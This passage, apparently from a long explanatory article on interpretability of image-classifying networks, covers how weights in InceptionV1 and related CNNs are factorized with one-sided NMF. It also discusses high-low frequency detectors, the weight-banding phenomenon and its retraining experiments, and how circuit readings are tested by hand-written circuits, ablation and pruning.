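Ordinary NMF, which requires both sets of factors to be non-negative, can handle this table, and here it has only one solution. A channel factor that contributes to the row for excitation on the left can't include channel 3 or 4, because no other factor could subtract them. Likewise, a factor that contributes to the row for inhibition on the left can't include channel 1 or 2. With two factors, one must therefore be proportional to (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and the other to (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting each spatial factor's inhibition rows from its excitation rows gives the signed maps (1, 0, -1) and (-1, 0, 1).

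The R package offers other ways to remove negative numbers, but they would distort a table of weights. Replacing negative weights with zero discards all inhibition. Taking absolute values turns the left and right rows into the same list, (1, 0.8, 1, 0.5), which merges the two groups. Adding 1 to every entry turns the zeros in the middle into ones, and the resulting factors, (2, 1.8, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.2, 2, 1.5), both contain channels 2 and 4.

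The stacked factorization still doesn't fix the scale or order of the factors. Doubling a channel factor and halving its spatial factor leaves the product unchanged, as does reordering the factors. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls a factorization "essentially unique" if it can vary only in these two ways. The order matters when researchers display three factors as red, green and blue, and *Weight Banding*, another Circuits article, uses a heuristic to keep the colours consistent from neuron to neuron.

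The stacked table has a unique factorization because of its zeros, and real tables may not have enough of them. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) describes how one solution can be transformed into others with the same error. For example, if two channels have weights (2, 1) at one position and (1, 2) at another, the factors (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). A reader would likely see two overlapping groups in the first pair of factors and two unrelated neurons in the second.

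A spatial factor may also differ from the average kernel map of the neurons in its group. In Ding and colleagues' example, with all vectors scaled to the same length, one entry was 0.29 in the k-means average but 0.05 in the semi-NMF factor. They proposed a stricter method, convex NMF, in which every factor must be a weighted average of actual columns. Its factors stayed close to the k-means averages, but the error rose to 0.30877. For weight diagrams, convex NMF would guarantee that each spatial factor resembles connections that exist in the network.

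### Drawing a factor

A channel factor is a list of numbers, and it needs a label as much as a single neuron does. The Circuits researchers made this label by optimizing an image for a weighted sum of activations, with the coefficients C[f, i] as weights. They used the same method for single kernel positions, with different weights.

They factorized activations before they factorized weights. Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks, has an example notebook that factorizes the mixed4d activations for a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups. Each row of the table is a position in the photograph, so a spatial factor shows where a group fires. ReLU makes the activations non-negative, so the notebook can use ordinary NMF without splitting anything. It then makes an image for each group and estimates how the group affects the network's answer. Two of the groups each add about 3.75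 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and slightly lower the score for "tiger cat".

The groups in that notebook are specific to one photograph, while a factorization of weights describes the network itself. The code for both is much the same. Lucent, a similar library for PyTorch, has a ChannelReducer tool that flattens an array with any number of dimensions, runs a standard factorization routine on it and restores its shape.

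A non-negative factor suits this kind of image better than a mixed-sign component, because every neuron in it can only raise the score. But as with the kernel positions, the image may show only one of several things the factor contains. The individual visualizations of the neurons with the largest coefficients are a useful check.

### Neurons that detect a change in texture

Within InceptionV1, the method has been applied most thoroughly to the fifteen texture neurons in mixed3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* names them after spatial frequency, which is high for a finely repeating pattern and low for a coarse or smooth one. Each neuron responds to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. The photographs that excite them most strongly often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's latticework or the small feathers on a hummingbird's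 head. Others have no object boundary where the texture changes. One neuron also fires at the edge between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark.

The researchers chose this family partly because it was unexpected. Vision systems would obviously have curve detectors, and a method that could explain only obvious features would be of limited use. They first checked what the neurons detect. Images optimized with a diversity term varied in other ways but always kept the contrast in frequency. They then drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered the full circle.

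This raised the question of where the orientation comes from. The article considers two hypotheses:

- **Equivariant→Equivariant.** Conv2d2 already contains neurons that detect a change in frequency in a particular direction, and mixed3a passes them on or refines them. Large curve detectors are built from small ones in this way.
- **Invariant→Equivariant.** Conv2d2 has neurons for high and low frequency but none for a directed change between them. The orientation comes from where each mixed3a neuron's weights are positive and negative.

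If the orientation already exists in conv2d2, two mixed3a neurons with different orientations should use different inputs, as the curve detectors do. Each oriented input should have a stripe of positive weights along the boundary it helps to detect. If the orientation arises in mixed3a, all fifteen neurons should use the same inputs, and only the arrangement of the weights should differ.

### The high-frequency and low-frequency factors

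Like mixed3a 110, the other detectors have two opposite kinds of kernel map, rotated to match their orientations. Surprisingly, the conv2d2 neurons fell into the same two clusters for each detector. One cluster appeared to respond to generally fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

The researchers used one-sided NMF to check that these clusters were real and to obtain a simpler description of them. They mention that they treat positive and negative influences separately, which fits the stacking procedure. They factorized the weights into six of the detectors from conv2d2, and did the same for conv2d1, one layer further back. In both cases they obtained a high-frequency factor (HF) and a low-frequency factor (LF). These are the five largest coefficients in each:

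| Input layer | Factor | Five largest coefficients | Fifth as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 59% |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 77% |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 60% |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 | 86% |

The scale of a channel factor is arbitrary, so the HF factor's larger coefficients don't make it more important. Coefficients can still be compared within a factor. No single neuron dominates any of the four factors, and the LF factors are spread more evenly over their leading neurons. A diagram that showed only the one or two strongest inputs would miss much of either group.

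The factors for conv2d1 need more caution, because they ignore the ReLUs of conv2d2. A factor is a sum over neurons, and ReLU acts on each neuron before the sum. Suppose a factor contains two neurons, each with a coefficient of 1, and their totals before ReLU are 2 and -1. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, so the factor's value is 2. Tracing the factor back through the weights as if it were a single neuron would add the totals first and give 1. *Visualizing Weights* lists this mismatch with the activation functions as a general disadvantage of factors. The two layers gave reassuringly similar results, but the conv2d2 factors are the better evidence.

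The spatial factors show how each detector combines the two groups. The LF factor excites a detector where it expects low frequencies and inhibits it where it expects high ones, and the HF factor does the opposite. The two maps are very close to symmetric, meaning that one is nearly the other with its signs reversed. A simplified detector with high frequency on its left shows why this arrangement works. Its HF weights are 1 on the left and -1 on the right, its LF weights are -1 and 1, and its bias is zero:

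| Left side | Right side | From HF | From LF | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coarse | Fine | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron does not respond to texture that is equally fine or coarse on both sides. It fires only when the texture changes between fine and coarse in a particular direction. Rotating both weight maps produces a detector for another orientation from the same two groups of inputs.

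The maps are nearly opposite, so one signed component, "high frequency minus low frequency", would probably fit these weights almost as well as the two factors. The two factors are therefore not evidence for two independent patterns of weights, but they do separate the input neurons into two groups that can be named and tested.

### Testing the factors on artificial textures

Images optimized for the two factors showed a generic fine pattern and a generic coarse one, but the HF factor might have responded only to the particular fine texture in its image. To test this, the researchers made artificial images, each with a single frequency, and measured each factor's response as they varied the pattern's frequency and orientation. The wavelength ranged from the full width of the image to a tenth of it.

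Both factors responded to the frequency of the patterns and varied little with orientation. Averaged over all orientations, the HF factor responded to high frequencies and the LF factor to low ones. The researchers didn't expect the responses to stay exactly constant as the patterns rotated, because the patterns were made of cosine waves at right angles to each other and didn't look exactly the same at every angle.

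This test is stronger evidence for the labels than the optimized images are, because the researchers chose the stimuli in advance and varied them systematically. But it covers only artificial patterns that varied mainly in frequency. The HF factor also seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta, as does one of its neurons, conv2d2 123. The article suggests that this may be why visualizations of the detectors show only those colours on the high-frequency side. "High frequency" is therefore a good name for what the group mainly does, but it doesn't cover everything the group responds to.

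The weights and the rotation test support the Invariant→Equivariant hypothesis. The same two groups of neurons feed the detectors, neither group has much preference for an orientation, and the weights rotate from one detector to the next. The rotation test alone wouldn't have been enough, since a sum over many oriented neurons can also ignore orientation. The more important evidence is that detectors with different orientations use the same neurons.

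Conv2d2 181 fits less neatly than the other input neurons. It detects a contrast in texture and already seems to have a spatial structure, so it could have passed its orientation to mixed3a. In that case, its map to mixed3a 70 should be a solid positive stripe down the middle. The map actually looks like those of the other high-frequency neurons, perhaps with slightly more positive weights overall. The researchers suggest that the neuron may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

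A factorization would tend to hide such an exception. Suppose the HF factor's map is (1, 0, -1) and one neuron's map is (1.2, 0.2, -0.8), which is the same pattern with 0.2 added everywhere. The best fit uses the HF factor with a coefficient of 1 and leaves an error of 0.2 at each position. The total squared error is only about 6 per cent of the neuron's total squared weight. A reader who sees just the two factors would miss this error, so anyone looking for a small Equivariant→Equivariant contribution would need to examine what remains after the factors are subtracted.

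### Whether the bottleneck produced the two factors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that the network's design may partly explain why the two factors came out so clearly. These detectors receive their conv2d2 input through a 1x1 bottleneck followed by a 3x3 convolution. The bottleneck combines input neurons in fixed proportions, and the 3x3 convolution arranges these combinations in space. This is nearly the same structure as a channel factor and a spatial factor.

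The bottleneck couldn't have forced this result, though. It has 96 channels in Szegedy and colleagues' design, more than enough for the six-detector table, which never needs more than 54 SVD components because it has only 54 rows. The bottleneck may still have made training more likely to gather similar inputs into shared channels.

The researchers responded by repeating the analysis on networks without this bottleneck between the layers they compared. They first found the detectors as individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. Each network's family of detectors covered the full circle of orientations. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet had at least some candidates, for changes from left to right and in both vertical directions.

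They then factorized the weights into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each gave one clear HF factor and one clear LF factor, again with nearly symmetric spatial maps. This answers the worry about the bottleneck well, because the same structure appeared in stored weights that aren't a product of two convolutions. It also makes the circuit less likely to be a peculiarity of InceptionV1.

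The researchers chose to extract the two strongest factors in each network, so the number of factors is not a finding. Both factors were easy to interpret and had the expected arrangement. The article shows this match in pictures but does not report how much of the weight the two factors account for. Plotting the remaining error against the number of factors would show how much the two-factor summary leaves out in each network.

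### A second family, and the problem of separate bases

Two factors also describe a second family well, in addition to the high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues show a circuit in which a generic colour factor and a black-and-white factor combine into neurons that detect colour on one side and black and white on the other. The weights again rotate from one neuron to the next, while most of the inputs have no orientation. Later neurons combine this family into detectors for black and white in the centre with colour around it, or the reverse.

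Factorization can also organize individual maps instead of replacing them. For mixed3b 208, which detects an absence of colour in its centre, *Visualizing Weights* sorts the eighteen strongest multiplied-out maps from conv2d2 into two rows by their factors. The reader sees the groups but can still inspect each neuron, so an exception like conv2d2 181 would remain visible.

Factorizing each family separately gives each one its own basis. The high-low frequency detectors have an HF and an LF factor, and the colour detectors have a colour and a black-and-white factor, but a single conv2d2 neuron may contribute to factors in both families. For example, a neuron might have a coefficient of 0.6 in the HF factor and 0.4 in the colour factor. Neither number shows that the two families share this input, and the two can't be compared directly because their scales differ. To find out how the families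 overlap, a researcher has to convert the factors back into neurons and compare the weights from each neuron.

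## Seeing a whole layer at once and the discovery of weight banding

Labelling and testing the high-frequency and low-frequency factors took a close study of a single family. One-sided NMF can also be used much more quickly, to draw a small coloured picture of each neuron's weights for a whole layer. *Visualizing Weights* recommends this version to newcomers because methods that are hard to use rarely catch on. These pictures also revealed a pattern that fills a whole layer, which the Circuits researchers named weight banding.

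### One coloured tile per neuron

The software factorizes each neuron's input weights separately into three components, whose spatial factors set the red, green and blue of each square in the tile. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, a neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed5b has 25 × 48 = 1,200 weights from its 48 bottleneck channels, but its tile contains only 75 numbers. A spatial factor can be negative, but a screen can't show a negative amount of red, so the software needs a convention such as drawing zero at medium brightness.

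Because the order of the factors is arbitrary, the same weights could produce a tile in any of six colourings. The colour-matching heuristic in *Weight Banding* makes the tiles comparable, but such a rule can also create patterns. For example, a rule that always gave red to the factor with the most weight in the top row would make every tile reddish at the top, even if the weights were random, but it couldn't make the colour constant along each row. Uniform colour along a tile's rows is therefore better evidence of structure than a colour that appears in the same place on many tiles.

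Channel numbers are arbitrary too, so the researchers sorted the tiles in each layer by similarity, using the three-factor versions of the weights. This places neurons with similar spatial patterns side by side and shows roughly how large each group is.

The tiles don't show what the inputs represent. A neuron excited by fur on its left can have a tile that looks the same as that of a neuron excited by car wheels on its left. Red may also represent different mixtures of inputs in different tiles. *Visualizing Weights* therefore presents the tiles as a sanity check and a first step. Tiles with smooth spatial shapes, like those it shows for ten neurons in mixed4d, indicate that training has produced some structure, which a researcher can investigate with labelled maps.

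### Horizontal stripes in the last layer

Ludwig Schubert came across banding by accident and thought it was a bug. In mixed5b, the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the tiles consist of horizontal stripes. No single weight is unusual, but the layer is strikingly uniform. *Weight Banding* compares the layer to muscle tissue, whose regular striations distinguish it from other tissues under a microscope. The stripes aren't always perfect, and some tiles have a little extra weight in the centre of the middle stripe.

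A striped tile means that a weight depends on the row of the kernel but hardly on the column:

W[dx, dy, i, o] ≈ w[dy, i, o]

Moving an input feature from the upper left to the upper right of the window then doesn't change its effect, but moving it from the top to the bottom does. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, point out that a kernel with all cells equal acts as a pooling step. It sums its input over the whole window and loses the exact location. A banded kernel does this within each row but keeps the rows separate.

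The researchers found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, a 19-layer network from 2014, but not in that of AlexNet. They suspected that the difference came from the layers that follow. InceptionV1 and ResNet50 apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel's final grid with its average. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this step as an alternative to large fully connected layers. The step has no weights, so it can't overfit, and it makes the network's output less sensitive to an object's position in the image. AlexNet instead has a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each position, and those weights vary strongly from the top of the image to the bottom.

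### Retraining networks to find the cause

Michael Petrov investigated which design choices produce the stripes. The team built a simple baseline network so that it could change one thing at a time. The network has six groups of convolutions separated by pooling layers. Global average pooling then reduces the final 7 by 7 grid to 512 numbers, which a fully connected layer turns into 1,001 outputs. The team trained the network on ImageNet's 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. The last convolutional layer, 5b, reliably developed stripes, and the two layers before it usually did too.

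| Version of the simplified network | Weights in the fully connected layer | Stripes in layer 5b |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 512,512 | horizontal |
| Trained on images rotated by 90 degrees | 512,512 | vertical |
| No global average pooling | 25,113,088 | none |
| Averaging along each row only | 3,587,584 | none, but clear stripes in 5a |

The rotated run was a check for errors. A bug or numerical quirk that favoured the rows of the weight array would have produced horizontal stripes again. Vertical stripes mean the direction comes from the photographs.

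Without global average pooling, the fully connected layer received all 49 positions separately, so it had 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted to its training images. The stripes disappeared, as the comparison with AlexNet had suggested. *Weight Banding* calls this "pretty strong evidence" that heavy pooling after the last convolutions causes banding. But the network gained access to position and also became much larger and overfitted, so this run alone can't show which change removed the stripes.

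Averaging along each row is a milder change. It preserves vertical position but discards horizontal position, and the fully connected layer grows only sevenfold. The stripes again disappeared from 5b, which suggests that access to vertical position was what mattered. But to the researchers' surprise, the layer before it, 5a, had clear stripes like those in the baseline's 5b. The baseline usually has some banding in 5a too, so these stripes may not have moved there from 5b.

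The team also modified the simplified network in several other ways, and the stripes persisted each time. Because banding survived these changes, the effect of removing the pooling is more informative.

To check that the results weren't peculiar to their small network, the researchers trained three standard architectures from scratch, each in three versions:

| Network | Unchanged | Rotated images | Pooling removed |
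|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | horizontal | vertical | no stripes |
| ResNet50 | horizontal | vertical | no stripes |
| VGG19 | horizontal | vertical | still horizontal |

Rotation had the expected effect in all three networks, but removing the pooling left VGG19's weights looking much as before. *Weight Banding* reports this exception without explaining it. The reason may be that VGG19's standard design has no global average pooling. Its last pooling step takes the maximum over 2 by 2 blocks of positions, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid, so its fully connected layers can already distinguish positions. If the retrained network kept this design, removing the step changed much less than it did in the other two. That would explain why the intervention failed, but it would make VGG19's stripes harder to explain, since AlexNet's fully connected layers also receive a grid of positions and AlexNet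 has no stripes.

### Whether the stripes preserve vertical position

The experiments showed that the orientation of the training images determines the direction of the stripes and that removing the pooling eliminates the stripes from the last layer in three of the four networks tested. The researchers go beyond these results when they suggest that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy.

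As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a sky detector fires at strength 1 throughout the top three rows of the seven-row final grid, and a grass detector does the same in the bottom four. Global average pooling turns these into 3/7 for sky and 4/7 for grass. An upside-down copy of the photograph gives the same averages, so the later layer can't distinguish the two pictures.

A neuron with a banded 3 by 3 kernel can preserve information about vertical arrangement through the pooling. Suppose it has a weight of 1 from the sky detector in each cell of the top row and from the grass detector in each cell of the bottom row, with a bias of -4. Along the horizon of the upright picture, its total is 3 + 3 - 4 = 2. In the upside-down picture, no position has sky above it and grass below it, so the total never exceeds 3 - 4 = -1 and the output after ReLU is zero everywhere. The neuron's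 average is therefore positive for the upright picture and zero for the upside-down one. This average preserves the relative position of sky above grass, whereas AlexNet's fully connected layer can also use the absolute height of each feature.

The explanation also gives a plausible reason for the direction of the bands. Gravity makes the top of a photograph differ from the bottom, but left and right are largely interchangeable. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020) uses this regularity in a network for labelling street scenes, where the road is usually low in the picture and the sky high. The network uses vertical position to set how strongly each channel counts in each row.

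Still, none of the experiments measured whether a banded network uses the vertical information its stripes could carry. The stripes in 5a fit the hypothesis poorly, because the final layer in that run already had access to vertical position. VGG19 also fits it poorly. A more modest reading is that late layers learn the vertical regularities of photographs whenever those help with classification, and that the type of pooling affects which layer does so.

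The researchers didn't know whether banding is good or bad for a network, and they made no recommendation to designers. Banding seems to encode something useful, but if spatial information had a more efficient route, the channels might be free to represent other relationships between features.

### Later evidence

Olah (2023) called banding "a particularly interesting example of a larger-scale structure" in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the future of the field, but added no new experiments. Other researchers have since published results that bear on the hypothesis while studying different questions.

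*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can retain information about position after global average pooling. The researchers placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell from its pooled channels. It was right 100 per cent of the time, even with 49 cells. In a second version, which randomly shuffled the pooled channels before the final layer, accuracy fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, depending on how the network padded its feature maps. The pattern of active channels had therefore encoded the photograph's position. The researchers could also recover positions from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs.

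This confirms that spatial information can pass through global average pooling, as the banding hypothesis requires, but it doesn't show that stripes carry that information. A perfect score on a 49-cell grid requires both the row and the column. Kernels that are uniform along each row are poorly suited to preserving the column, so networks must have other ways to encode position. A direct test would compare how accurately one can read the row and the column from the pooled channels of networks with and without stripes. If the hypothesis is right, stripes should help more with the row than with the column.

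Large studies of kernels give only indirect evidence. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3 by 3 kernels from 647 trained networks and compared them by depth. Kernels in the last tenth of the layers differed most from the rest. It also scored the diversity of each layer's kernels by entropy, which is low when a few patterns account for most of the variation. Average entropy fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

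Banding would lower this score because a 3 by 3 kernel with uniform rows can vary in only three independent ways. A perfectly banded layer would score at most log₁₀ 3 (about 0.48), compared with a maximum of log₁₀ 9 (about 0.95) for unrestricted kernels. But a layer full of rescaled copies of one kernel would score even lower, and Gavrikov and Keuper found signs of such layers in networks that were too large for their task. The low scores near the end are therefore compatible with banding but are not evidence for it.

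Tomasini and colleagues found that training VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG19, to classify ImageNet images made the kernels smoother in every layer except the first. But a measure of smoothness alone can't detect a preference for horizontal stripes, because a gradual change from top to bottom is as smooth as one from left to right.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained VGG-type networks and calculated which spatial patterns accounted for most of the variation among each layer's kernels. From the second layer onwards, these patterns were much the same at every depth, and the layers differed mainly in how strong each pattern was. The same patterns appeared with different kernel sizes and image collections, and even when the training labels were random. If this also holds for the networks with banding, the stripes could be top-to-bottom patterns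 that earlier layers also contain but that are stronger in the last layer, rather than a new kind of pattern. Researchers could check this by comparing how much of each layer's variation is vertical and how much is horizontal, in networks trained with and without global average pooling.

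## How readings of the weights were tested

A figure can show every weight correctly and still suggest an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Researchers therefore test a reading of a particular circuit by changing the input or the weights and observing what the neurons do. In the banding experiments, researchers instead changed a network's training and then looked at its weights.

A neuron's strongest inputs can make it look like a curve detector even when it doesn't fire on a photograph of a curve. Suppose a figure shows the five strongest inputs to a neuron in mixed3b, and each adds 0.4 to the neuron's total on that photograph. If 200 of the neuron's 251 other inputs each subtract 0.01 and the rest contribute nothing, they cancel the five exactly, and with a bias of zero the neuron doesn't fire.

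A correct reading should predict how the neuron responds to images that nobody used to form it, and what happens when someone edits the weights. It should also be complete enough for a person to build a working copy from it. In a 2020 talk, Olah asked "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and answered with one example of an edit and one of a copy.

### Predictions about new images

According to the reading of the mixed3b curve detectors, each one adds up short pieces of line or curve along its arc, so it should respond partially to a drawn corner if one of the corner's sides lies along that arc. The Circuits researchers drew corners in many orientations and found these partial responses. They formed two bands, one for each side of the corner, and were strongest where the bands met. As the researchers rounded the corners into arcs, the responses grew and the space between the bands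 filled in.

The kernel maps also show that early curve detectors inhibit later ones with the opposite orientation. ReLU hides inhibition, so the researchers looked at the totals before ReLU. The photographs with the lowest totals for mixed3b 379 contained curves turned more than 45 degrees from that neuron's preferred orientation, as the negative weights would suggest.

Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The reading of the weights explains the broad shape of the detector's response but not this sensitivity.

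Tests with new images, like the earlier ones on the high-frequency and low-frequency factors, mainly show what a neuron responds to. Two different circuits could produce the same responses, so a claim about the weights needs a test that involves the weights.

### A curve circuit written by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that detects curves using weights chosen by a person instead of by training. Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it. It has hundreds of neurons in five layers, and a short Python program fills in their weights. Olah calls it a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rewriting a program without copying its code. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports that the researcher chose the weights from their own understanding, without looking at the original network.

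The algorithm has three stages:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes in one orientation, combine into rough line detectors.
2. The rough line detectors combine into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors.
3. The lines and early curves combine into full curve detectors.

At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from the neurons for simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, less than one per cent of InceptionV1's weights. Shah estimates that the rotational symmetry within each family reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters.

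The researchers then showed both sets of detectors synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones", and Olah and colleagues write that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Both phrases describe a resemblance, not a measured error. Even so, this is the best evidence for any reading of InceptionV1's weights. The programmer could not have chosen the weights from a vague account of how curve detectors work, and an account with the wrong signs would have produced detectors for something else.

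The match shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to produce similar responses to drawn curves. It doesn't show that the natural circuit's other weights are idle. Shah notes that the hand-written version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. A simplified example shows how undrawn weights could account for such a difference. Let c be the excitation a detector receives from a curve, t the excitation it receives from short lines within a texture, and u the inhibition it receives from texture detectors:

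hand-written = ReLU(c + t)

natural = ReLU(c + t − u)

On a plain synthetic curve, t and u are both zero, so the two detectors give the same output. Testing only on such curves would therefore not reveal the missing weights. On a patch of fur without a curve, c is zero, but t and u might both be 2. The hand-written detector then gives 2 and the natural one gives 0.

The natural network has inputs that could play this role. Cammarata found that its early shape detectors receive input from increasingly sophisticated texture neurons with each layer. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors.

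A harder test would put the hand-written circuit inside InceptionV1 and measure how well the network still classifies photographs, which contain colours and textures that drawn curves lack. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said that one can replace part of a network with hand-written weights that explain it. He didn't say how accurate the network remained.

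### Removing part of the dog-head circuit

The hand-written circuit tests whether an algorithm is sufficient, while deleting a neuron tests whether the network depends on it. If the dog-head circuit has separate left-facing and right-facing pathways, deleting a right-facing neuron should cause errors on right-facing animals but few on left-facing ones.

Olah's slides report that the first half of this prediction held. Dropping the right-facing detector for a head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slide describes the result in one sentence, without numbers. It doesn't give the number of photographs, the species or the error rate before the edit, and it doesn't mention left-facing animals.

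The missing comparison matters because a different reading predicts the same result. If the deleted neuron detected dogs in general and the network relied on it heavily, right-facing dogs would also suffer. Only the left-facing dogs would distinguish the two readings:

| Reading of the deleted neuron | Right-facing animals | Left-facing animals |
|---|---|---|
| Detects right-facing heads with necks | more errors | little change |
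| Detects dogs in general | more errors | more errors |

The case would be even stronger if deleting the left-facing partner produced the reverse pattern. Neuroscientists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

The size of the effect would also be informative. Olah and colleagues mention more direct routes from parts of a head to the later head detectors that bypass the left and right pathways. If these routes carry much of the signal, deleting one neuron should make the network miss only some right-facing animals. Missing all of them would suggest that the direct routes matter little.

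Deleting a whole neuron also doesn't test the spatial pattern of its weights, which was the most striking part of the reading. A more specific edit would mirror the kernel maps from the head detectors to the head-with-neck neuron. If the reading is right, the neuron should then respond best to a head on the wrong side of the neck. Olah and colleagues wrote in March 2020 that they planned a later article on this circuit that would test their theory by editing the weights. The slide is consistent with their theory but much weaker evidence than the hand-written curve circuit.

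### How surprising the rotated network was

Olah and colleagues provide a different sort of evidence. They changed a network's architecture to force 16 rotations, trained it, and predicted which features would form. They call the appearance of familiar families in mixed3b "a pretty non-trivial prediction".

The design guaranteed families of rotated detectors, with weights between them that rotate too. Training determined only which feature each family detects, so the matches with InceptionV1's families are the informative result.

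How much these findings count as evidence depends on how likely they were anyway. Olah and colleagues had already seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, as well as in networks trained on photographs of places. Someone who had never looked at a kernel map could have guessed that another network trained on ImageNet would have them. Suppose the chance of finding curve detectors was 95 per cent if the group understood InceptionV1 correctly and 80 per cent if it didn't. Finding them would then raise the odds that the group was right by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The oriented fur detectors were harder to guess, so finding them is stronger evidence.

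The article presents the matches but doesn't report how many of InceptionV1's families had no counterpart. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the matches confirm a precise prediction or come from a search that was likely to find something. The network's "abysmal" accuracy makes the matches more notable, because the features formed even in a poorly tuned network, but it also means that the network computes something rather different from InceptionV1.

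The same network could have provided a better test of the weights. Forced rotation guarantees that a kernel map turns from one neuron to the next, but it doesn't determine the pattern within a single map, so finding an arc of positive weights between the network's early and late curve detectors would have been a new confirmation of the tangent algorithm.

### Keeping only the connections a neuron needs

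These tests all concern circuits that people had already studied closely, but pruning can test any neuron. Researchers delete most of the connections that lead to the neuron and check whether it still behaves as before. Hamblin and colleagues present their version as a way to automate and validate circuits like those in the Distill articles. Their method can also extend a diagram back through earlier layers, for example to show how the network builds the window detector that feeds a car detector.

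Their method looks for a small set of weights that minimizes the total change in a neuron f over a collection of photographs x:

Σ | f(x; all weights) − f(x; kept weights) |

Each weight must either keep its trained value or become zero. Engineers who prune a network to save computation usually retrain it afterwards, but here retraining could create a circuit that the original network didn't have. The method relies on scores because there are far too many possible sets of weights to try them all.

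Neurons varied greatly in how many kernels they needed. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version trained to push groups of weights towards zero, every neuron's activations had a correlation above 0.99 with its original activations when half of the relevant kernels remained. Some neurons still responded much as before with only 0.1 per cent of the kernels, while others degraded quickly as kernels were removed.

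Correlation is a lenient measure. If a pruned neuron always gave half its original activation plus 3, the correlation would still be perfect, although later neurons would receive very different inputs. Hamblin and colleagues also measured the correlation on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to score the kernels, so the result may overstate how well the circuits work on new photographs.

Pruning can correct a reading of a neuron, as it did for conv3:56 in AlexNet. The neuron's feature visualization suggests something complicated, but the most important connections in its pruned circuit of 13 kernels mainly detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the neuron's window. For these diagrams, the researchers made new feature visualizations from the pruned circuit, so that the pictures and the displayed weights represent the same computation.

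Pruning can also show whether a neuron runs one algorithm or several. Another AlexNet neuron, conv5:9, responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. It might detect a subtle property they share, or it might combine two separate computations. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit that preserved its response to terriers and another that preserved its response to metal. As they removed more kernels, each circuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits shared much of the first layer and diverged after that.

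As a control, the researchers mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves and extracted a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves, so the separation came from the categories, not the pruning procedure. A single kernel diagram for conv5:9 would have shown two mechanisms as one.

A third neuron, conv4:53, detects concentric circles, much like the circle detectors that InceptionV1 builds from curves. The researchers drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, then extracted the circuit for one arc. That circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes but not to arcs in other orientations. A circuit for an arc in a second orientation shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, again through separate circuits for different orientations. These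 results support the general reading that a circle detector assembles oriented pieces, and they come from a network where nobody had first inferred that algorithm from the kernel maps.

### Deleting connections can improve a classifier

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (2025), Hamblin's colleagues Andrade and Konkle later applied pruning to AlexNet's 1,000 output neurons, one for each category. They scored each weight by its estimated contribution to the category's neuron and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They then replaced the original neuron's output with the pruned circuit's and measured "circuit substitution accuracy", which is how often the network correctly assigned photographs to that category, minus how often it did so wrongly. Unlike the earlier correlations, this measure used new photographs, 30 per category.

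In a related conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), the circuits were much smaller:

| Result | Connections kept | Score relative to the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Andrade and Konkle, average | 45.3% | 90.9% |
| Andrade and colleagues, median | 5.0% | 85% |
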